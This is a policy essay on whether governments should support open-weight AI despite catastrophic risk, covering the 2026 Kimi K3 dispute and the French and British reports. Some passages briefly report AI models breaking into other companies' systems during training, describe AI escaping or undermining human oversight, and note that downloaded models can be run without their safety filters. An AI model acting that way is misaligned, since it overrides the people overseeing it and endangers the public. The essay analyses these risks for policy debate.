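# Catastrophic risk and government support for open-weight AI

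## What open release and catastrophic risk mean, and how they came into one dispute

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are public, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Several governments want developers to publish powerful models this way. Open models cost little to use, firms and researchers can adapt them, and they make it harder for a handful of companies to control the technology. Many safety researchers argue that a sufficiently capable model could help someone kill huge numbers of people or could escape human control, and that nobody can take a model back once its weights are public. Some official reports have concluded that this danger is too remote to shape policy. Since the summer of 2026, the dispute has also been about China, whose companies now publish most of the strongest open models.

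### What a developer publishes and what it gives up

A large language model is an enormous collection of numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts them until the system can predict text, and the numbers then hold much of what the model has learned, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the disputes of 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone with a copy of a model's numbers and enough hardware can run it.

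People who use a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers, but they never get a copy of the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a scale from fully closed to fully open. Outsiders have no access to the most closed models. They can use others through an app, or through a programming interface that may also let them fine-tune the model (train it further for a task of their own). Next come models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek's R1. The most open models are those whose developers also release the training code and data.

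Only that far end is open source in the sense programmers give the term. Politicians and companies often use "open source" for any model that can be downloaded, but without the code and data, outsiders cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it. Licences can forbid some uses but may not prevent them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. The paper treats access to the weights as what matters for risk, because a person needs the weights to repurpose the model.

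"Frontier" also has more than one definition. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) uses it for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The argument over open release is mostly about ability, and a computing threshold can miss capable models. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, takes much less computing than training from scratch, so an open model might rival the best in ability and still fall below California's threshold.

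A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer cut off access to the model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The developer of an open-weight model could not have obeyed such an order.

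A developer that releases a model openly loses other controls besides the ability to withdraw it. A company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests, ban the people who make them, and filter inputs and outputs. Once strangers run the model on their own machines, they decide whether to keep any of these safeguards. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that anyone with the technical background can write code that runs the model without its filters. The developer can still issue a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers. It does little to stop a determined person, who can use a stored copy or find one elsewhere.

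Supporters of openness mostly accept this. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July 2026 industry letter posted by Microsoft, grants that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. When OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, it reasoned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it had to test what a malicious person could turn the model into as well as the model itself, so it built and tested hostile versions of the larger one in-house. A developer can monitor a closed model after release and fix problems, but it has to get the judgement right before releasing an open one, because any mistake will remain in the copies other people hold.

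### Two routes to catastrophe

The California law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

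Existential risk is the extreme end of this range, where the outcome is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Because the range runs from 50 deaths to extinction, opponents can easily argue about different outcomes without realizing it. For example, an official may call catastrophe remote with extinction in mind, and a critic may reply that it is near while thinking of an engineered outbreak that kills thousands.

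Either outcome can happen in two ways. The first is misuse, where a model makes someone who wants to do harm better at it. The second is loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. The governments at Bletchley recognised both when they wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Experts are far more divided over the second. Bengio and colleagues report that some find outcomes as bad as extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

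Open release affects misuse directly, because it gives more people access to the model without the developer's safeguards. Its effect on loss of control is less clear. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a loss of control: the system can undermine oversight, it tends to use that ability, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A developer that publishes weights can no longer control where the system is deployed. Publishing them also weakens one of the sceptics' reassurances, which depends on monitoring that the developer can no longer do.

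But closed models can escape control too. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in 2026 that models had broken into other companies' systems during training, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese news-agency report on the White House's review of AI models. Some people who fear loss of control most also see a case for openness. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* is by a writer who worries most about an AI takeover that could kill most or all of humanity, but who thinks that open-weight models, other things equal, reduce that risk because safety researchers can work on them and because they make the public more aware of what AI can do. A person can therefore consistently think that publishing a model makes a biological attack more likely and a takeover less likely, and their overall verdict will depend on how large they think each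 risk is.

### From Bletchley to Kimi K3

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union jointly stated that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. Their statement did not address whether developers should publish their models' weights. Official reports in France, Britain and the United States took up that question in 2024, and some played down the catastrophic danger. One of these reports, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, weighed a wide range of benefits against risks to national security and public safety.

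In 2025 the focus shifted to competition. In January President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. In February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Özcan and colleagues report that 64 signatories at that month's Paris summit endorsed open-source AI for the public without addressing the particular problems of advanced models. The United States and Britain did not sign. But California enacted its law on catastrophic risk that September.

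The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in China), with results close to those of the best American models, and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Caixin Global's *Moonshot Open Sources Kimi K3 as US China AI Tensions Intensify* (2026) describes what followed. On 22 July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the company could face sanctions or be placed on the Entity List, the US export blacklist, if the government confirmed theft. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang led 25 organisations in the open letter, which urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter had 132 signatories by 28 July and more than 270 by 3 August.

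Moonshot published the weights on schedule. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter in *Our position on open-weights models*. He denied ever having sought a ban and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Beijing rejected the distillation charges as baseless and called the threats "technological bullying", the German broadcaster DW reported.

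Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. But in a joint report issued on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) treated Chinese open-weight releases as a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent, and recommended building an American alternative.

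### Who has money in it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to models without releasing the weights, and a free model of nearly the same quality threatens their prices. One observer in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) thought chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they saw a serious competitor. Amodei replies that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but that this has never been the goal and a ban would not stop the people most likely to do harm.

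Commercial interest only partly explains the labs' positions. OpenAI and Google have the same business as Anthropic but signed Huang's letter, which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism".

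Open-model developers have their own reasons to publish. Moonshot still sells subscriptions and access to K3 through its own servers, which demand swamped within three days. The company was heading for a stock-market listing when Nusca (2026) wrote *What will the White House do about China's new AI models*. US export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing weights gets around part of the shortage, because other companies then run the model on their own computers and spread it further. Western developers such as Mistral in France and Reflection and Poolside in the United States seek income from hosting, adapting models for customers, and software agents.

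Chip and cloud companies have a simpler interest. Nvidia sells processors to whoever runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers. A strong model that any firm may host gives more firms a reason to buy or rent, no matter who developed it. All three companies signed the letter, as did AMD, Intel and CoreWeave. Google has interests on both sides because it has closed models to protect and also sells cloud services. These interests are a reason to check the factual claims behind each argument, though they don't show that anyone's argument is wrong.

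### Four ways of setting the risk aside

People who say that policy should set catastrophic risk aside can mean four different things.

People may deny the risk, thinking that the catastrophe will not happen or is too improbable to worry about. Experts who believe AI systems will never be able to escape control deny it, at least for that route to catastrophe. Evidence about what models can do is directly relevant to their view.

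Legislators may postpone action on catastrophic risk. California's did so for part of the field, in a law devoted to that risk. They found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk "in the future", and that more legislation "may be needed at that time". Postponement is reasonable if warning comes early enough to act on. That condition is hard to meet when a release can't be reversed, and Özcan and colleagues object that a dangerous threshold may come to light only after someone has published the model that crossed it.

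Some people may rank catastrophic risk below another concern. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, opens with the claim that policies impeding open-weight development would be the greatest single threat to American leadership in AI. Someone can believe that and also believe that the catastrophic danger is real and present. They should then compare the danger with the threat to American leadership, but tests of models help assess only the danger.

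Finally, they may accept rules against the risk but exempt open models from them. In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing new frontier models before release, which reportedly leaves out American open-weight models. According to Xinhua, it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, and companies submit them voluntarily. An exemption needs a reason to treat open models differently, but the most obvious difference is that nobody can recall them, which seems to be a reason not to exempt them.

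Arguments in this dispute often shift between these positions. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Axios, in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), that America would win the AI race on its present course and that the danger lay in "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear" and companies' self-interest. "Hysteria" suggests that there is little to fear, while the talk of a race suggests that winning matters more than whatever danger exists. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does not support the other. The Brookings commentary similarly moves from the importance of American leadership to the claim that open-weight models are not inherently less secure.

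The White House exemption is even harder to interpret. Xinhua reported that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities increase sharply, which sounds like postponement. But Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the administration had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether officials thought open models were harmless, thought they were too far behind to matter yet, or simply wanted American ones to spread.

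## The case for setting catastrophic risk aside

The fullest official statements of this view come from France and Britain, and both date from early 2024. In September 2023 the French government appointed the French AI Commission, a group of 15 people, to help make the country a leader in AI. The commission published *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024) the following March and asked for €5 billion of public investment a year for five years. Its members included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French open-weight developer Mistral. The members gave the text their "general approval" as a majority consensus, so LeCun and Mensch may not have agreed with every sentence.

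The British text is *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), by the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's upper house. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses. The French commissioners argued mainly from AI's capabilities and limits, whereas the British peers were more concerned with what ministers were neglecting while they worried about safety.

### Limited systems and a speculative danger

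In one section of its report, the French commission asked whether people should be afraid of AI and answered, "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant." It added that today's AI would not lead to the end of humanity. The word "today's" is important because most of the commission's case concerns the systems of 2024.

The commissioners noted that a language model builds its answer by predicting one fragment of text after another, and concluded that such models "do not understand the meaning of words, images or sound" and that people supply the meaning themselves. They did report that one model had beaten 90% of human candidates on certain American bar exams, and that algorithms had diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors. But some of these tests were far from real working conditions, and the answers might have been in the training data. A person who passes the bar exam probably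 knows a good deal of law, but the commissioners saw no reason to assume the same of a model.

This is a fair warning about exam scores, but it doesn't settle much about danger, because someone who wants to make a poison needs correct instructions, whether or not the model understands them. The commissioners therefore needed separate evidence on misuse. For weapons, they cited an experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and concluded that generative AI did not seem to make chemical or biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did. On cybercrime, they saw no sign that AI would permanently favour attackers if defenders adopted it too.

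The commissioners also compared AI with the railways. People once wrongly feared that the speed of trains would blind passengers, but trains did cause serious accidents, and governments had to respond. They wanted a similarly proportionate response to AI. In practice this means learning from accidents, which works well as long as the accidents are small enough to recover from.

In a later section, the commission told readers to prepare for machines that surpass people "in many, many areas", though gradually and on an uncertain timetable. The bad future it described has information bubbles, displaced workers and a few companies holding the most advanced technology, but no engineered epidemic or AI that people cannot stop. The commission called an existential threat "still hypothetical" and said it could not be "the alpha and omega" of policy. Safety researchers have since alleged errors in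 the report, but its main argument is easy to follow: the danger does not exist yet and may never exist, while other harms already do.

LeCun has made a more ambitious version of this argument. He holds that language models lack a working understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that making them bigger won't change that. In a post on X in May 2024, he wrote that before anyone urgently works out how to control AI much smarter than people, somebody needs at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared people worried about such AI to people in 1925 demanding safety rules for passenger jets, before anyone had invented the turbojet. If he is right, the danger is remote and most safety work on superhuman AI is also premature, because engineers can only make a machine safe once they know roughly how it will work.

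The jet comparison is the best argument in this part of the case, but it applies only to loss of control. It doesn't address misuse, because a system with no plans of its own can still help a person carry out a harmful one. On misuse, LeCun argues, much as the commission does, that models mostly repeat what people can already find.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, argued in August of that year that the "doomer" predictions had failed, because no laboratory had used self-improving AI to get far ahead of the others. He said that several companies had models of similar quality and that competition was keeping any one of them from taking control. This is evidence against a catastrophe in which a single developer or its AI gets far ahead of everyone else, but not against an attack using a model that many people have.

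### What ministers could have been doing instead

The Lords committee said the British government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It cited changes made during 2023. In April, ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce to build British AI capability and encourage people to adopt safe models. By September, they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, to reflect its work on risk, and had disbanded two advisory bodies whose jobs included promoting the benefits of AI. In November, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, while the work on public-sector adoption stayed in the department. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the committee that the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

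The peers also thought a country needs a strong AI industry to do safety work well. Moez Draief, managing director of Mozilla.ai, told them that people often learn the skills needed for safety work by building commercial models. If the best engineers move abroad, the government will struggle to hire people who can test a model, and other countries will give less weight to its views on international standards. By this argument, even a minister who cares only about preventing catastrophe should spend more time on commerce.

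Ministers and officials disputed the charge. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, said the national security problem was urgent and had to come before the opportunities. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said the work had remained balanced even if the public rhetoric had changed. The Lords committee's own figures give McLean some support. It put the institute's budget at about £400 million to the end of the decade, and recorded £1.4 billion announced in 2023 alone for a supercomputer and other computing facilities. The charge seems right about speeches and ministers' attention, but less so about spending.

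Vice President JD Vance pressed the same point harder at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". In a later passage that people often leave out when they quote the speech, he said this did not mean dropping all safety concerns, "but focus matters", and the focus now should be on the opportunity. In that passage, at least, he ranked the risk below the opportunity but did not deny that it existed.

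### Who gains from the fear

Regulatory capture occurs when the rules for an industry come to serve some of its companies at the public's expense. According to the Lords committee, this can happen because companies lobby for it or because officials who lack technical knowledge come to depend on a small group of company experts. In AI, critics suspect that large developers' warnings of catastrophe lead governments to require licences and tests that those developers can afford but their smaller rivals cannot. Open-weight developers also worry that a law making them responsible for whatever strangers do with a published model might force them to stop publishing.

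Several witnesses raised this worry with the committee. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned against letting large AI companies use "speculative claims of AI risk" to form a "government-protected cartel". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that incumbents would distract policymakers with improbable dangers. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes image models, said governments had previously done too little about digital competition and ended up with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". The peers agreed that the risk of capture was "real and growing".

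The French commission had a similar suspicion about states. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American cloud companies to tell the government when foreign customers used their machines to train large models with potential for malicious cyber use. A box in the commission's report, credited to the French Treasury, warns that these rules help reinforce "American domination" because they hinder foreign AI development and make economic spying easier. Figures elsewhere in the report explain the commission's unease: one American company had 80% of the world market in designing graphics processors, the chips that train AI, and American investment in AI was 20 times France's.

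The French Treasury's officials described an effect in this passage and offered no evidence about motive, though people sometimes read it as accusing Washington of a bid for dominance. A register of who is training large models could help a government notice a dangerous one, but also spy on foreign companies. The French had reason to object to the second use even if Washington sincerely intended the first. Trump has since rescinded the order, so the complaint is now mostly useful for showing how safety rules look to a country without its own chip or cloud giants.

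In October 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI, which he said would be the real catastrophe. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the criticism preposterous. Vance told the Paris summit that when a huge incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the public or the incumbent will benefit. Sacks wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups.

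The suspicion is reasonable, and anyone drafting a rule should check whom it would keep out of the market. But commercial motives on either side are very little evidence of whether the danger is real. Those who raise the suspicion have interests too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and LeCun and Mensch each worked for a developer of open models while they sat on a commission that recommended public support for such models. The Lords committee was more even-handed on this point than most of its witnesses, and found that open and closed developers were each seeking rules that suited them. It recommended that officials have outsiders challenge their proposals, consult publicly on technical standards, and measure how each new policy affects competition. A government can do all of this and still test models.

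### What openness was supposed to bring

The French commission based its support for open models on a comparison with closed ones. It accepted that AI might carry risks that justify more caution than ordinary open-source software does. On biological and cyber risks, it found no evidence that open models were worse, partly because users could already get around some of the safeguards on closed ones. It did find that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and made non-consensual images easier to create. But because models that could do these things were already widely available online, it concluded that restricting new ones would not help and that open models posed no "significant additional risk".

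This is an argument about marginal risk, and it's a good one for models no more capable than those already in circulation. It doesn't apply to a model with a new and dangerous capability, because no earlier model with that capability is available to make the restriction pointless.

In favour of openness, the commissioners listed immediate benefits. Outsiders can inspect an open model and help to secure it. Companies can adapt it to their own needs without training one from scratch, which saves energy and money. New firms can enter the market more cheaply, and the commissioners cited research that countries contributing more to open-source software produce more and better start-ups. They did not want to ban or penalise closed models. They asked the state to give open developers legal certainty, so that a volunteer would not be liable for what a company later did with a model, and to fund work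 that private firms neglect, such as adapting models to rare languages.

During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act in late 2023, Mensch compared models to programming languages and said that regulators should check the safety of the products people build with them. Programming languages are not licensed, even though people can use them to write viruses. The comparison fits products such as a bank's chatbot or a hiring tool, which a regulator can inspect when a company puts them on the market. It fits misuse less well, because a person planning an attack with downloaded weights never brings a product to market. Mensch also dismisses the larger fears. He told the New York Times in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence was about "creating God", and that as an atheist he did not believe in it.

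The Lords committee supported competition more strongly than openness itself. It asked the government to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy without favouring open models over closed ones, and to avoid stifling "low-risk" open providers. The minister, Viscount Camrose, told the committee that he would strongly favour open models if they could be frozen at their present level, but that he worried about what the next generation would enable malicious people to do. The peers agreed that the rapid spread of highly capable open models was a credible security risk, but thought an outright ban would be disproportionate and probably wouldn't work. Instead, they wanted the AI Safety Institute to find ways to track models after release and to review whether some types of model were safe to publish.

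### What the two reports kept

Most people encountered the Lords report as a complaint about too much attention to safety. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), a news item from a British society for technology lawyers, opened with the government's "narrow view of AI safety". Antoniou (2024), in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*, wrote of its "disproportionate emphasis" on the subject. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, encouraged this reading. In a statement quoted in *large language models and generative ai house of lords report*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, she warned against missing an "AI goldrush" out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks".

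The Lords committee called concerns about existential risk exaggerated, but it treated catastrophic risk as a separate matter. It thought a catastrophe unlikely within three years but would not rule one out, in part because open models were spreading. McLean told the committee that scientists had no agreed warning signs for such a catastrophe. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" that needed immediate attention, and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish the likely engineering routes to catastrophe and the signs to watch for.

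The Lords committee also set a high bar for "catastrophe", defining it as more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under California's law but only "significant" in the Lords' table. So the committee's judgment that catastrophe is unlikely doesn't cover some very bad events.

The peers wanted mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models and said it would be "naïve" to rely on developers' promises. The government would see the results and have powers to make developers follow safety recommendations, suspend a release, and order websites to take down a dangerous model. The committee asked that the tests not put undue barriers in front of open developers, but it did not exempt them. These proposals are much closer to what Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for in July 2026 than to anything Sacks has proposed.

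The French commission kept fewer precautions against catastrophic risk, though more than its answer of "No" suggests. Its members thought it essential for France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems in order to anticipate new risks. They also proposed a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards. But they advised dividing responsibility for the new European rules among existing regulators rather than giving it to a single French safety office, and they did not propose giving the state the power to stop a release.

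### Where the advocates stand in 2026

Sacks has changed his position the least. He was still arguing against AI regulation after Kimi K3 appeared, though by then he had left his post as AI adviser.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, AMI Labs, on the premise that language models are the wrong approach to advanced AI. That November, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model to automate a spying campaign, LeCun told a worried American senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence". In January 2026 he was still telling the Financial Times that language models were a dead end for superintelligence. He has tied his career to that claim, which suggests that he believes it but also makes it harder for him to change his mind.

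Mensch's company still publishes open-weight models, which is good evidence that he still stands by his case for openness. It is weaker evidence that he still holds the same view of catastrophic risk, because a developer of open models could revise that view without changing its business.

Vance's position is the hardest to classify. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read a well-known scenario of AI takeover, and he doubted that the United States could safely pause if China did not. The White House's August 2026 testing framework is hard to reconcile with the tone of the Paris speech, though its reported exemption for American open-weight models fits Vance's argument about opportunity. The framework is the administration's policy, not a statement of his own beliefs.

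### The argument in five premises

Put together from its best sources, the case runs as follows.

1. **Current systems are limited.** This is a claim of fact, and it was about the models of 2024. Anyone who relies on it now has to show that it holds for the models of 2026, some of which have broken into other companies' systems during training.
2. **The catastrophic danger is speculative.** It is a matter of fact whether anyone has shown a clear route from a model to mass death. How much proof a government should wait for is a judgement of priority, and the word "speculative" tends to hide it.
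3. **Attention is scarce, and nearer matters deserve it more.** Scarcity is a fact. The ranking is a judgement, and people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about it.
4. **Fear of catastrophe serves incumbents.** This is a claim of fact about who benefits from particular rules. It gives a reason to write the rules differently, and no reason to think the danger small.
5. **Openness brings benefits now.** This is also a claim of fact, and the best supported of the five. It is a judgement that these benefits outweigh the risk of publishing a given model.

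The conclusion is that governments should support open-weight models and not let catastrophic risk shape their policy on them. The fifth premise is almost enough to justify that support, as long as the models are no more dangerous than what people already have. Setting catastrophic risk aside depends heavily on the first two premises, because scarce attention is a poor reason to neglect a danger that is both large and close. The Lords committee accepted versions of the last three premises but still wanted compulsory tests, because it was not sure enough of the first two to go without testing.

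## The objections of safety researchers to the French and British reports

Critics of the two reports mostly attacked the first two premises, that AI systems are limited and that catastrophe is speculative. The French critics were campaigners and researchers outside government, while the British critics included members of the House of Lords, which debated its committee's report on 21 November 2024. Both groups thought the reports covered only the near future.

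### The volunteers' counter-report

Pause IA is the French branch of a movement that wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI models. Volunteers led by Maxime Fournes of Pause IA spent about 400 hours on a reply to the French commission. They called it *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), a play on the commission's own title, and 14 experts and five organisations endorsed it. An English draft of its summary, *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, makes seven criticisms, some of which the volunteers changed before publication:

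1. The commission ignored the warnings of most AI experts and gave no reason.
2. It did not anticipate how AI would develop in the short term.
3. It left out the whole scientific field of AI safety.
4. It distorted data and facts to support an overly optimistic view.
5. It played down the risks it did identify, especially to jobs and cybersecurity.
6. It did not apply the precautionary principle (the idea that governments should act against grave harm before they have full proof) to risks that could be catastrophic.
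7. It was less rigorous than similar reports from other countries.

The volunteers wanted the government to change the commission's membership, consult safety experts urgently, publish an addendum on the neglected risks and open a public debate. France was to host an international AI summit in February 2025, and they hoped it would use the summit to lead on safety. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a new French organisation that develops tests for AI risks and tries to interest officials in them, responded to the commission separately. France had very few organisations of this kind in 2024, which may partly explain why the commission had no member from the field of AI safety.

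### How the criticisms hold up

The first criticism is too strong. Elsewhere in the same draft, the volunteers refer to "a significant portion of AI experts" and to a majority of AI safety experts, which are both smaller claims. People who choose to work on AI safety are usually worried already, so a majority of them is not a majority of the field. The commissioners also gave some reasons for their view, such as the way language models build sentences and the RAND experiment on weapons, though these concerned existing models. Still, the complaint is reasonable even if only "a significant portion" of experts are worried, because a commission that disagrees with many leading researchers about whether a danger is real should answer them properly.

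The volunteers also accuse the commissioners of confusing two public warnings and miscounting the signatories. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the sentence on extinction but not the call for a pause. A reader who confused the two might think that only people who wanted to stop AI development had warned of extinction, when some of the signatories were developing AI themselves.

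The volunteers have a point about the tone. The summary of *AI: Our Ambition for France* dismisses "the horror scenarios put forward by some", and the first chapter is titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". When the commissioners warned that France might "risk losing control of our future", they were talking about falling behind the United States and China.

The draft's phrase "complete omission" overstates the commission's neglect of AI safety research. Safety research in the broad sense includes testing what models can do, and the commissioners gave a section of their report to France's capacity to evaluate AI systems. They also wanted their proposed World AI Organization to define how people should audit these systems. But they showed little interest in the problem that worries safety researchers most, and that defines the field in the narrow sense: how AI systems come to act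 against their makers' intentions, and how to prevent this. The side-effects and dangers in the commission's summary include stereotypes, leaks of confidential information, cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of technology in a few hands, but not loss of control.

The most important objection is that the commission judged risk only by past capabilities. The volunteers said the commissioners implicitly assumed "a sudden halt in technological progress". That isn't quite right, because the commissioners asked for "ambitious forward-looking work" on AI and included a section on machines smarter than people. They also estimated that automation could double France's annual growth and leave its economy €250 billion to €420 billion larger after ten years, and they thought AI might raise the growth rate permanently by speeding up research.

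The commission's co-chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure. Aghion went further than the report at a parliamentary hearing on 26 March 2024. He told members that AI could improve itself and was therefore an extraordinary research tool, according to *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), the record kept by OPECST, parliament's science and technology office. Safety researchers fear AI partly because it might improve itself. The commissioners evidently gave much more thought to far more capable systems when they considered growth than when they considered danger. This inconsistency is a better reason to criticize them than the one the volunteers gave.

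The commission's work on jobs has a similar weakness. The volunteers say that the commission "openly manipulates data", partly because it cites a study estimating that 30% of work is at risk and then concludes that the effect on employment will be positive. At the hearing, Aghion described the commission's own new study of a large sample of French companies. Those that adopted AI had created more jobs than they cut, though they seemed to lose jobs in administration and marketing when they used AI there. He reported the losses as well as the gains, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of manipulation. But the study looked back over three or four years, so many of the companies in it must have adopted AI before ChatGPT existed. It is therefore weak evidence about the effect of systems that do a skilled person's whole job.

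This backward-looking approach matters most for open models. The commission's reassurance about them covered only the models of early 2024, but its investment plan was to run for five years, during which French developers would train and publish new models.

### Two sentences on hacking

The volunteers complain that the commission dismissed cyber risk in two sentences, even though AI was already beating 88% of human hackers in some competitions. The commissioners did put cyberattacks first in their summary's list of malicious acts that AI makes possible, and they argued in the body of the report that AI would not permanently favour attackers if defenders adopted it too. But that argument needed more than two sentences, because even a temporary advantage for attackers could mean several bad years while defenders catch up.

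The published counter-report gives the volunteers' 88% figure for hacking competitions as a result for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in 2023. The draft summary links to both open letters but not to any source on hacking. In most such competitions, people solve puzzles that the organisers have designed to be solvable, and many of the entrants are students. A model's rank depends on who entered, which puzzles it attempted and how much a person helped it. Beating 88% of the entrants is impressive, but it is very different from breaking into a company that is defending itself. The commissioners had warned that exam scores often come from tests that are very unlike real working conditions, and the volunteers should have applied that warning here.

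But the volunteers were right about where AI was heading, and the commissioners were too relaxed about it. Two years later, models were breaking into other companies' systems during training.

### Lord Strasburger's objection

The volunteers' comparison with other countries' reports is fair, at least for Britain. The Lords committee defined a catastrophe, judged how soon one might happen and asked for warning signs, all of which the French commission could have done. But some peers thought even this was too little.

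Twelve peers spoke in the November debate recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), and most of them focused on copyright, computing power and economic growth. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, concentrated on loss of control. He thought tight international regulation might reduce misuse, though he didn't know how anyone would stop malicious people in places with no rules. He saw no obvious answer to AI systems that became more intelligent than people and pursued their own goals.

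He then turned to the committee's text, which gave existential risk a "non-zero likelihood" but did not expect it to materialise within three years. He found this "not very reassuring for those of us who hope to live longer". He counted seven paragraphs on existential risk out of 259. The committee had also written that it hoped concerns about existential risk would decline as people understood the technology better. He told the House, "I am not happy to rely on hope where existential risk is concerned."

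The paragraph count is weak evidence, because the committee dealt with catastrophic misuse separately and at greater length. His complaint about hope is stronger, because better understanding might show that the danger is smaller or larger than people feared, and a committee that admits to an "intelligence blind spot" cannot know which.

Strasburger mainly argued that even a very low probability of existential disaster calls for action, because nobody gets a second chance after one. He quoted the astronomer Lord Rees, who had compared such action to buying fire insurance for a house. The comparison shows why a small chance of disaster can justify some precaution, but not how much, since insurers know roughly how often houses burn down and nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI.

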